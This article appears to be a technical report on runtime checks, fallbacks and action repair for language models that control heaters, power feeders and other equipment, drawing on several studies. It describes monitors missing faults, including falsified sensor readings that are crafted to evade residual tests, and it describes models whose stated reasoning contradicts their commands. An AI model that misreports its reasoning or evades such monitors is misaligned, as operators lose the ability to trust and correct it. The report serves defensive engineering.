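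This doesn't settle the matter for heaters. On the familiar tasks of one test set, the written plans were always correct and most failures came from the movements, so following the plan was the right correction. But if a heater controller misreads the temperature as 20.0 °C, making the command match a rationale based on that reading would turn on the heat. The comparison with the other method was also uneven, because that method's scoring model interpreted new instructions poorly. Wu and colleagues also predicted outcomes with copies of the same simulator in which they tested the arm, so their predictions were more accurate than they would be for real equipment. Their check draws on both views, since it compares the plan with the predicted effect of the movements, not with a description of them.

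The power feeder case is evidence against automatic blocking. None of the dispatcher's 18 false curtailment statements came with an unsafe action, so a rule that blocked every mismatch would have stopped 18 safe commands.

The cost of blocking depends on what happens instead. Suppose a mismatch leads the software to leave both of the enclosure's devices off for a minute. If the blocked command was full heat, this avoids a rise of 0.5 °C. If it was the fan alone, the enclosure misses a fall of 0.8 °C. If p is the share of mismatches in which the command is full heat, and the rest are sound, blocking helps on average only when

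0.5p > 0.8(1 − p),

which means p must be above 62%. If a reliable thermostat takes over instead and runs the fan, blocking a sound command costs nothing, and any p above zero is enough.

In the enclosure, software doesn't need to estimate p, because it can calculate the effect of each command. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how good that calculation is. In one of the Norwegian examples, the box was at 25 °C, and both the setpoint and the outside temperature were 20 °C. The prompt discouraged use of the fan, so GPT-4o left both devices off and explained that the box would cool by itself. A real box would cool, because it loses heat through its walls, but the study's formula omits this loss and gives a constant 25 °C. A check based on the formula would therefore reject GPT-4o's explanation, even though it is true of real boxes.

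When a tested formula predicts a command's effect well, it makes sense to base the decision to send the command on that predicted effect, and to record the mismatch between the reasoning and the action. If no such formula exists, or the effect takes hours to appear, a contradiction between labelled fields may be the only warning, and blocking the command is safer if the fallback is sound. A contradiction that software finds only by searching free text is much weaker evidence, as the poker results show.

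A mismatch is worth recording even when the command is right. When the Norwegian box was five degrees too warm, Gemma-3 correctly ran the fan with the heater off, but its stated reasoning was that the heater had to be on to lower the temperature. A check of the command's effect would have found no error. Gemma-3 produced the same answer, word for word, when the box was already at its setpoint, and that time the fan made the box too cold.

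## When the sensor data are wrong or out of date

Every check described so far compares the model's answer with the sensor readings, or with a calculation based on them. If a reading is wrong, an answer that matches it can still damage the equipment.

### A consistent answer to a false reading

Suppose the enclosure's thermometer sticks at 20.0 °C while the air inside is at 26.0 °C. The outside air is at 18.0 °C, the setpoint is 22.0 °C, and the last heater level was 0.5. The model writes, "The enclosure is 2.0 °C below the setpoint, so the heater runs at full power", predicts a rise of 0.5 °C and returns h = 1, f = 0. The stated gap matches the logged reading, the modelled change of +0.5 °C is towards the setpoint and equals the prediction, and no hand-written rule fires.

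A minute later, the air is at 26.5 °C, but the thermometer still reads 20.0 °C, so the next prompt gives the model the same reason to heat. The formula gives 31.0 °C after ten minutes and 56.0 °C after an hour, although a real box would level off sooner because it loses heat through its walls.

The more elaborate checks use the same false reading. Five sampled answers will probably agree. A digital twin that takes its starting temperature from the thermometer predicts that the enclosure will reach 22.0 °C in four minutes. An anomaly detector won't flag heating at 20.0 °C if the log contains many such steps. The rules would even block the command that the enclosure needs, which is to run the fan alone. The calculated change is −0.1 × (20.0 − 18.0) = −0.2 °C, away from the setpoint, so the setpoint rule flags the command.

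This is a sensor fault, not a hallucination, so a more capable model would do no better unless its prompt contained other evidence about the temperature.

### The drifting sensor in a simulated sawmill

The Swedish research institute RISE encountered this problem in a simulated sawmill, according to the trade magazine Elektroniktidningen. AI agents monitored a timber dryer, diagnosed faults and could request actions within preset limits. A moisture sensor gradually began to give wrong values, and none of the tested models identified the fault. The false readings led to damaged timber in the simulation, and no alarm went off.

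The magazine's account doesn't include the models' names or the number of runs, so readers can't calculate a failure rate. It also leaves unclear what else the agents could measure. If the faulty sensor was their only source of information about moisture, they couldn't have detected the fault by reasoning, and the dryer needed another instrument. If they also had the weight of the timber or the humidity of the exhaust air, they overlooked usable evidence, and a short program that compared the instruments might have caught the fault. Joakim Eriksson, who built the simulator, told the magazine that an agent is only as good as what its tools let it see. His remark fits the first explanation better but doesn't rule out the second.

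The work is part of OTTO, a project that connects industrial control systems to modern IT. The project runs from April 2026 to April 2029, according to its funding agency's record (Vinnova, *Operational Technology for Reliable Interoperability*), so the trial is an early result.

### How readings go wrong

A stuck sensor repeats one value. A working sensor's readings usually vary in the last digit, so a long run of identical values is suspicious unless the sensor rounds coarsely or the process is very steady.

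Drift is harder to see because the controller compensates for it. In the leaky enclosure, the heater has to run at 0.5 to hold 22.0 °C when it is 18.0 °C outside. If the thermometer's reading falls behind the true temperature by another 0.01 °C every minute, a controller that holds the reading at 22.0 °C has to keep raising the heater level, while the log shows a steady temperature. After 200 minutes, the air is at 24.0 °C, and the only sign of the drift is that the heater level has risen to 0.77.

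Delayed readings were correct when the sensor took them. In the enclosure with the fan, the fan cools the air from 26.0 °C to below 22.0 °C in the seventh minute. If every reading arrives five minutes late, the model receives that reading and switches the fan off in the twelfth minute, when the air is already at 20.3 °C. The model may then turn on the heater, again too late, and the temperature can start to swing.

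A number can also be accurate and current but lack a unit or context. Elektroniktidningen gives the example of 50 degrees, which is normal in a timber dryer but a sign of serious trouble in a cooling system. Even a stated unit may not be enough. A board with 1 kg of dry wood and 0.25 kg of water has a moisture content of 25% relative to its dry weight but 20% relative to its total weight, and both figures look reasonable. RISE is therefore developing ways to attach a description to each measurement that states what the sensor measures, where it sits, which unit it uses and which values are plausible in that process. In its project description *Semantic data readiness for standardized industrial collaboration*, AI Sweden, the Swedish centre for applied AI, likewise calls for industrial data to be unambiguous across systems as well as correct.

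Falsified readings differ from these faults because someone chooses the values. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists fake sensor readings generated by a trained model as a threat to industrial control. A residual test measures disagreement, so it can miss readings altered to agree with one another and with the physical model. Power-system researchers showed this for grid operators' bad-data tests before anyone tried language models on grids.

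Isolating the check from the controller does not help against false inputs. Longari and colleagues built a semantic check for antilock brakes that protects sensor readings once they reach the processor. But they treat data from external sensors as trusted and rely on other measures to secure the network.

### What independent evidence adds

The equipment's response to the last command is often the simplest evidence of a sensor fault. After a minute of full heat, the stuck thermometer should read 20.5 °C, but it reads 20.0 °C. The residual of −0.5 °C is well beyond the tolerance of 0.2 °C, so the software can detect the fault while the air is at 26.5 °C. It only has to store one reading and one command.

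This comparison works only if the command should have changed the reading. If the thermometer sticks at 22.0 °C, the right command for that reading is to leave both devices off. The formula then predicts no change and the thermometer shows none, so the comparison misses the fault. To check for this, the software can run a small test, such as half heat for one minute, and look for a rise of 0.25 °C. Longari and colleagues mention attack detectors for other physical systems that similarly trigger events and analyse how the system responds. Each test disturbs the process, so an engineer has to decide how often the equipment can tolerate one.

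A reading that doesn't rise doesn't identify the faulty part, because a broken heater or an open lid would have the same effect. A second thermometer reading 26.0 °C would narrow this down, and the disagreement would be visible before the first wrong command. With only two thermometers, the software can't determine which is wrong. With three, it can use the median, which is 25.9 °C for readings of 20.0, 25.9 and 26.0 °C. This protection depends on the thermometers failing independently, and three that share a cable or a calibration error can all be wrong together.

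A balance equation can check a sensor against other quantities, without a second copy of the same sensor. In the leaky enclosure, the heater level of 0.77 adds enough heat to warm the air by 0.385 °C a minute. At 22.0 °C, the walls would remove only 0.25 °C a minute, so the air should be getting warmer. Since the reading is steady, either the air is really at about 24 °C or the box is losing heat in some other way. A similar calculation works for a timber dryer, because the water that leaves the wood must also leave the dryer, as moist air or condensate.

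A timestamp shows only how old a value is. The sensor has to add it at the moment of measurement, because a gateway that stamps messages on arrival makes old data look new.

The table applies three of these kinds of evidence to the faults above.

| Fault | Second thermometer | Timestamp | Response to the last command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck value | Finds it at once if the true temperature differs | Misses it if the sensor keeps sending new messages | Finds it if the command should have changed the reading |
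| Drift | Finds it once the gap exceeds the tolerance | Misses it | Finds it late, or by adding up many steps |
| Delay | Finds it while the temperature is changing, unless both readings are late | Finds it | Often finds it after a change of command |
| Missing unit | Finds it if the second unit is known | Misses it | Can find it, since a Fahrenheit reading changes 1.8 times as much |
| Coordinated falsification | Finds it only if the second reading is out of the attacker's reach | Misses it if the stamps are false too | Misses it if the false readings imitate the expected response |

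### Old messages and the cost of memory

Suppose a software fault sends the model a complete sensor context from yesterday. The inside temperature, outside temperature and previous heater level are consistent with one another because they were all true at the same time, and the model's answer is consistent with them. A detector that scores each step separately therefore finds no inconsistency. GridAnchor likewise missed most stale messages on the simulated power feeder.

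Software that remembers only the previous step can detect the moment when the old data begin. If the last reading was 23.2 °C and the fan was running, the next one should be about 22.7 °C, so a replayed reading of 26.0 °C is 3.3 degrees too high. But if yesterday's messages continue in their original order, each one is consistent with the one before. From then on, the software can recognise them only by their timestamps, or because today's commands differ from yesterday's and the readings don't respond to them.

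Slow drift requires a longer memory, which can still be very compact. A cumulative sum, a standard method in quality control, adds up small residuals that all point in the same direction. If r is the predicted change minus the observed change, the software updates one stored number S at every step:

S ← max(0, S + r − k).

The allowance k absorbs ordinary error, and the software raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold. In the leaky enclosure with the drifting thermometer, r grows slowly because the formula predicts more and more warming that the reading doesn't show. A fixed tolerance of 0.2 °C per step triggers an alarm only after 305 minutes, when the thermometer is off by about 3 degrees. With k = 0.05 and a threshold of 0.5, the cumulative sum triggers one after 104 minutes, when the thermometer is off by about 1 degree. The example leaves out noise, which would force the engineer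 to raise k or the threshold and accept a later alarm. An anomaly detector could also react around this time, since the heater level of 0.65 is three standard deviations above the normal value for 22.0 °C. However, its flag would appear to indicate a fault in the model's command rather than in the thermometer.

Detectors that learn whole sequences need more data, computing time and storage. With ten values per step, a window of 60 steps has 600 values. The Mahalanobis distance then needs up to 180,900 numbers, compared with 65 for a single step, and most of them are covariances that have to be estimated from clean data. Consecutive windows share 59 of their 60 steps, so an additional hour of log adds much less information than 60 non-overlapping windows would. Computing time and storage are still modest, but collecting enough clean data can take months.

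A single bad reading also stays in a 60-step memory window for an hour and can raise the scores of 60 successive steps. Replacing a sensor or changing a setpoint produces a sequence that may not be in the log, even if every step in it is sound. Someone therefore has to tell the software about maintenance and deliberate changes, and reset its memory after them.

### Checking the data before they reach the prompt

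Software can run many of these tests before it sends the model a request. Ghorbani, Suleimenova and colleagues, in *Trustworthy Data Foundations for AI-Driven Analytics in Distributed IoT* (2026), describe such a procedure for HOMEPOT, a platform that manages networked devices and sensors. Its language model explains faults to staff and doesn't control equipment, but the procedure would suit an LLM controller as well. The data have to pass three gates in order:

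- The first gate tests whether the interfaces respond and whether every message has the required fields, in the right format and within fixed ranges.
- The second requires that no key field is empty, that timestamps deviate by at most 5 seconds, and that no more than 60 seconds pass between messages. It also flags physically impossible values, such as a utilisation above 100%.
- The third examines the finished prompt. All its blocks have to be present and in a fixed order, alerts need explicit identifiers, and the text has to stay within its length limit.

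If any gate fails, the system restricts what the model may do. After a failure at the first gate, the model reports only the status of the devices. After a failure at the second, it may still summarise what it can observe, but it marks the text as unfit for an audit and makes no confident recommendations. After a failure at the third, it gives only cautious summaries and proposes no actions.

Ghorbani and colleagues ran a ten-day pilot with ten devices and more than 140,000 telemetry samples and health checks. The key fields were 100% complete, and the longest gap between messages was under a minute. These figures show that the data arrived regularly, but not that the gates can recognise a plausible reading that is false.

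The enclosure's stuck thermometer would pass all three gates if it sent a correctly stamped 20.0 °C every minute, because the value would be present, recent and possible. HOMEPOT's storage filter could make such a fault harder to find afterwards. It saves a snapshot of each device's metrics every five minutes and adds others only after a restart or when a metric changes significantly, so a stuck sensor would leave much the same record as a steady process.

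The second gate could also check whether each new reading shows the change that the last command should have produced. It would reject the stuck 20.0 °C reading at the second step, before the model received another prompt. By then the enclosure would have warmed by half a degree.

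## What to do after a check raises a flag

The equipment keeps running when a check rejects a command. The enclosure's heater, for example, stays at its last level until the software sends another command, so an engineer has to decide in advance what happens after a flag. The six usual responses are safe under different conditions.

| Response | Safe when | How it can go wrong in the enclosure |
|---|---|---|
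| Ask the model again and name the contradiction | There is time, and the current command does no harm meanwhile | The heater stays on while the model answers |
| Replace the doubtful input and ask again | A recent, trusted value exists | A reading from ten minutes ago replaces a correct one |
| Change the command as little as possible | A formula predicts the effect on every limit that matters | The formula starts from a stuck thermometer |
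| Hold the last command | It stays harmless for as long as the fault can last | Full heat continues past the setpoint |
| Hand over to a conventional controller | It has sound readings and takes over early enough | A thermostat with the same stuck thermometer also heats |
| Call an operator | The process can wait | Ten minutes of full heat add 5 °C |

### Holding the last command

Engineers faced this choice long before language models. When a network lost a controller's message, the actuator could either hold its last command or go to zero. *Optimal Control for Discrete-time NCSs with Input Delay and Markovian Packet Losses* (2020) describes holding as better in most cases, especially while the system is still moving towards its target. *Formation Control in Multi-Agent Systems Over Packet Dropping Links* (2015) reports that neither is better in general, so engineers have to simulate or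 test both.

For example, suppose the heater in the leaky version of the enclosure is at 0.5, the level that holds 22.0 °C, and the model's answers are unreadable for ten minutes. Leaving the heater at 0.5 keeps the temperature at 22.0 °C, while switching it off lets the temperature fall to 20.1 °C.

In the enclosure without leaks, suppose the temperature is 21.5 °C and the model correctly chooses full heat for the next minute. The temperature then reaches the setpoint of 22.0 °C, but the model's next answer is unreadable. If the software holds the last command, the enclosure reaches 27.0 °C after ten more minutes. Switching the heater off would have kept it at 22.0 °C.

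Keeping the fan running would be much less dangerous, because it can't cool the enclosure below the outside temperature. An engineer therefore has to work out what would happen if each command continued.

A lost message also gives no reason to doubt the previous command, whereas a hallucination may have already affected it. If the model misread the temperature for several steps before a check flagged the error, the previous command was based on the same mistake. The software should hold only a command that passed its checks, and only for a limited time. One strategy for lost messages likewise discards a held signal once it is too old.

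Holding the model's last valid output is safest when a conventional controller keeps working underneath. In *LLM-Steered Power Allocation for Parallel QPSK-AWGN Channels* (2026), a language model only sets priorities for dividing transmission power among radio channels, and a conventional algorithm enforces the power limit whatever the model returns. If the model fails, the last valid priorities stay in force and the system merely stops adapting. *Agentic AI-RAN* (2026), a design for mobile networks, continues the last validated plan if the model doesn't answer in time, but switches to conservative defaults if the answer fails validation.

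### Asking the model again

The simplest retry repeats the prompt. In the simulated oven, the software did this after an invalid answer, before it fell back on the coded relay. The researchers recommend two or three retries. But their model always chose its most probable token, so an identical prompt would normally produce the same invalid answer. The validation run had no invalid answers, so it tested neither the retries nor the fallback.

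A retry is more useful if the model gets new information. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) recommend in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* that a rejection include the limit, the amount by which the command exceeded it, and the actuator. For the enclosure, the new prompt could state that h = 0.8 with the fan off raises the temperature by 0.4 °C, although the rationale was that it would fall. They expect this to work much faster than a general rejection, but report no measurements. They would allow many retries when the check is a rule that takes little compute and few when it is a simulation, and would stop when the same kind of failure keeps recurring.

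*Closed-Loop Control with Rule-Aligned Small Language Models and Multi-Agent Self-Correction* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) tested corrective hints in a simulated room. A model with 1.5 billion parameters chose one of five heating and cooling levels. If its choice differed from a hand-written expert rule, a second small model wrote a hint about the mistake without revealing the answer. On 1,500 samples, the first model matched the rule 96.67% of the time, averaging 0.38 retries and 3.84 seconds per decision. GPT-4o averaged fewer retries, 0.16, but matched the rule only 93.07% of the time.

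Even if the hints help the model, they are of little use in this controller, because the check has already calculated the expert's command and the software sends it once the retries run out. As printed, the algorithm always gives the room the expert's command sooner or later. However, the published temperature curves differ between models, so the experiments may have left out the step that sends the expert's command after the retries. Asking the model again makes more sense when the software can recognise a bad command but has no good one available.

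### Heaters that stayed on during the retries

Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, tested repeated prompting on real equipment. In their design, one agent monitors the plant and a second proposes an action. A simulation predicts the result, and a validation agent accepts the action or lists the limits it breaks. A reprompting agent then turns that list into a new prompt. If no proposal passes within a fixed number of rounds, a conservative fallback or an operator takes over.

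They first tried this loop on an abstract task, finding a route from a faulty state to normal operation through a diagram of permitted transitions. GPT-4o always found a valid route within five retries. A small Llama model found one in only 30% of the largest diagrams, with 3.6 retries on average. Most retries repeated a path the model had already tried, despite an instruction in the prompt to avoid those paths.

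In the second test, a language model controlled two small laboratory heaters while a fan blew on one of them. The model had to hold their average temperature at a target by setting each heater between 0 and 0.3 watts. One check tested whether the average would move closer to the target, and another tested whether the powers were in range. After the last permitted round, the software sent the best command found. The account of this test includes no mention of a conservative fallback at that point.

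On the real equipment, a decision took 34.18 seconds on average and up to 72.69 seconds. Meanwhile, the heaters kept running on the previous command, so the latest readings no longer matched the state the model had been reasoning about. Vyas and Mercangöz think these conflicting data led to more retries and longer delays, during which the temperature moved further.

Decisions took 12.49 seconds on average in a simulation that paused for planning. With GPT-3.5, the loop made 39 temperature corrections and 20 power corrections on the real heaters, compared with 19 temperature corrections and no power corrections in the simulation. The difference fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because room conditions and starting temperatures also varied on the real equipment.

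The comparison was with a PID controller, a conventional program that calculates its output from the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change.

| | PID, average error | GPT-3.5, average error |
|---|---|---|
| Real heaters | 0.76 | 1.03 |
| Simulation | 0.21 | 0.62 |

The model's error was 35% larger than PID's on the real heaters and almost three times as large in the simulation, although Vyas and Mercangöz call the performance similar. GPT-4o controlled the simulated heaters more smoothly than GPT-3.5 but had a larger error, 0.82, and needed 32 temperature corrections. The researchers conclude that PID remains the best choice where delays matter.

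Some of the corrections also relied on poor arithmetic. The reprompting step asked a language model to calculate the temperatures 30 seconds ahead, and in a published comparison one such prediction was 3.31 degrees too high at 30 seconds. Ordinary code should do this calculation and put the result in the prompt.

The same drift can occur in the enclosure. Suppose the air is at 21.9 °C, the heater is still at full power from the previous step, and the model takes 34 seconds to produce an acceptable answer. It returns h = 0.2, which would have brought the air from 21.9 °C to exactly 22.0 °C. But the air has reached 22.2 °C by then, and the command warms it further. The software should therefore switch to a harmless command before asking again, and check the accepted answer against a new reading before sending it.

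The response to a flag also needs a deadline. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026), on models that control robots, sets the deadline at one control period if the system repeats the last command after a missed step. It measures latency by the 95th percentile, the time within which 95% of answers arrive. Even if the average is 34 seconds, well within the enclosure's one-minute step, an answer that takes 73 seconds misses the deadline.

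### Handing over to a controller or a person

A thermostat is a good fallback because it could run the enclosure without a language model. But it relies on the same thermometer as the model, so if a check flags the thermometer, switching both devices off is safer.

The handover also has to come early enough for the fallback to prevent the damage. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) sets this condition for any runtime monitor. Suppose the plant in the enclosure tolerates at most 30.0 °C, the heater at full power warms the enclosure by 0.5 °C a minute, and the software gets one reading a minute. The software then has to act by 29.5 °C, because if it ignores a reading of 29.6 °C, the next one will be 30.1 °C.

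An operator needs more time to respond, so the software first has to put the equipment into a state in which it can safely be left. The enclosure without leaks can be left indefinitely with both devices off. A chemical reactor whose contents keep releasing heat may need active cooling until someone arrives. False alarms are also a bigger problem here, because each one calls a person unnecessarily.

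Frequent handovers give up whatever the language model was supposed to contribute. *SIGMA* (2026), a traffic-control system, falls back to a simpler configuration when its language model fails. If J is a measure of performance and p the share of failures, the expected result is

(1 − p)J_full + pJ_fallback.

In simulations, performance moved towards that of the fallback as p increased. False alarms add to p just as real errors do.

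### GridAnchor's sequence

Bahi and Masrur combine several responses on their simulated power feeder. If the verifier flags nothing, the dispatcher's action goes ahead unchanged. Otherwise the software works through the chain of programs from the beginning:

1. It replaces each flagged forecast with the last value of the same quantity that passed verification.
2. It runs the voltage estimator again with the corrected forecast. If an estimate is still flagged, the software replaces it with a value reconstructed by the verifier.
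3. If any input has changed, it asks the dispatcher once more and checks the new message.
4. If that message is still flagged, it repairs the action.

Replacing the inputs, which is called grounding, corrects errors that the dispatcher inherited from them. Asking again with the same inputs would not correct those errors. If the dispatcher's message is unreadable, the software keeps the previous action and repairs that action, so a command that is no longer suitable doesn't go through unchecked.

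Replacement values need to be chosen carefully. When the researchers used the last verified value for voltages as well as forecasts, the old voltages differed so much from the current ones that the repair needed a very wide safety margin. The system then curtailed 1,434 MWh of wind and solar power on the validation days, compared with 158 MWh for an expert controller that knew the true state of the grid.

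### The smallest safe change

The repair searches for the action closest to the dispatcher's proposal that keeps every voltage within limits. Suppose the enclosure is at 26.0 °C, its upper limit is 25.5 °C, and the model returns h = 0.8 with the fan on. The temperature would fall only to 25.6 °C. Lowering the heater to 0.6 would bring it to exactly 25.5 °C, and adding a margin of 0.1 °C for errors in the formula lowers the repaired level to 0.4. This command is safe, but the heater still works against the fan, and the best command would have been h = 0.

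For the feeder, let u_D be the proposed action, u the repaired one, and vₙ(u) the predicted voltage at bus n. The software minimises

(u − u_D)ᵀW(u − u_D) + ρ Σ sₙ

subject to

0.95 + m − sₙ ≤ vₙ(u) ≤ 1.05 − m + sₙ and sₙ ≥ 0

for every bus, with u inside the limits of the devices. The first term measures the change to the action, and W puts batteries and curtailment on comparable scales. The slack sₙ lets the program return an answer even when no action meets all the limits, but ρ = 10,000 makes using it very expensive.

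The margin m covers errors in the predicted voltages. Bahi and Masrur first calculated it from clean voltage estimates and got 0.00174 per unit. That was large enough at only 33.2% of repaired steps, because repairs happen when something has gone wrong and the corrected estimates are less accurate than usual. They recalculated the margin from 319 repaired steps and got 0.00669, so the program aims to keep voltages below 1.0433. On the test days, the new margin covered the error at 95.6% of repaired steps, against a target of 95%, but at only 84.0% of those where an error was under way in the forecaster or estimator.

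### Results with the repair switched on

The researchers let the programs control the simulated grid on 16 test days, in three runs with about 126 planted errors each. A bus-step is one bus during one 15-minute step. Each detector in the table triggered the same sequence and used the same repair margin, but the simpler ones replaced every flagged value with the last verified one. The safety filter repaired every action without checking for errors.

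| Protection | Bus-steps outside the voltage band | Hallucinated actions executed per run | Energy curtailed (MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0700% | 37.7 | 30.1 |
| Autoencoder | 0.0119% | 6.3 | 38.8 |
| Isolation forest | 0.0054% | 9.7 | 33.9 |
| Self-consistency | 0.0009% | 0.3 | 40.1 |
| Bad-data test | 0.0002% | 0 | 32.2 |
| Digital twin | 0.0002% | 0 | 32.2 |
| GridAnchor | 0 | 0 | 32.7 |
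| Safety filter | 0 | 0 | 50.0 |
| Expert with the true state | 0 | 0 | 30.0 |

On these 16 days, GridAnchor kept every bus within the voltage band and curtailed 8.9% more energy than the expert. In the worst unprotected case, a unit error by the dispatcher raised the voltage to 1.067. With GridAnchor, the same step ended at 1.043. On the validation days, GridAnchor did not keep every bus within the band, but it reduced the share of bus-steps outside it from 0.3401% without protection to 0.0089%.

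The simpler detectors performed nearly as well as GridAnchor, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The digital twin and the bad-data test each left 0.0002% outside the band, equivalent to one bus for 15 minutes across all three runs. Hand-written rules left 0.0022% outside the band. The comparison may even understate how well the simpler detectors perform, because the margin was calibrated for GridAnchor's way of replacing values, not theirs.

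### How much the detector contributes

The repair provided most of the protection. The safety filter prevented every violation without a detector. In a separate run of GridAnchor with no voltage margin, voltage left the band in 0.0141% of bus-steps. Leaving out the second request to the dispatcher did not affect safety in that test, and curtailment fell slightly, from 33.6 to 33.4 MWh.

The detector still matters if the repair depends on it, because an unsafe action it misses goes straight to the equipment. This happened with the isolation forest and the autoencoder. The digital twin misses wrong forecasts but still did very well here, because only 3 of the 257 errors planted in the forecaster and estimator led to an unsafe executed action. Most unsafe actions came from the dispatcher's own errors.

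False alarms have little effect at the repair stage, which replaces a flagged action with the closest permitted one. If the action already meets the limits by the required margin, repair leaves it unchanged. A safe command with a false rationale can therefore go ahead.

Grounding is more sensitive to false alarms. In the detection tests, when GridAnchor flagged at least one claim in a step, an average of 85% of the flagged claims were correct. The software may therefore replace many good values with older or reconstructed ones. Bahi and Masrur recommend testing this on many more days before using it on a real plant. In the closed-loop runs, GridAnchor asked the dispatcher again in 18.9% of steps and repaired the action in 6.4%.

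The detector mainly saved energy. The always-on filter curtailed 53% more energy than GridAnchor and raised the operating cost from about 45,100 to 52,600 euros. This is probably because the dispatcher had learned from an expert that stays only 0.004 per unit inside the voltage limits. A filter with a wider margin changes many of the dispatcher's sound actions, while GridAnchor applies the margin only after a flag.

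The filter alone would have been enough on these days if the only goal were to stay within the voltage band and curtailment had no downside. But a filter prevents only violations that its own model can predict. If the enclosure had limits of 15 and 30 °C, a filter would accept full heat at 26.0 °C because the next reading would be 26.5 °C, which is within the limits. If the language model kept repeating the command, the temperature would reach 30.0 °C after eight minutes. The filter would then block further heating, but the enclosure would already be eight degrees above its setpoint. The setpoint rule would have flagged the first command.

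An engineer could apply a narrow-margin filter to every action and add a detector that widens the margin or switches to the thermostat after a flag. The filter would still limit the damage when the detector misses an error, without applying the wide margin to every sound command. Bahi and Masrur did not test this combination.
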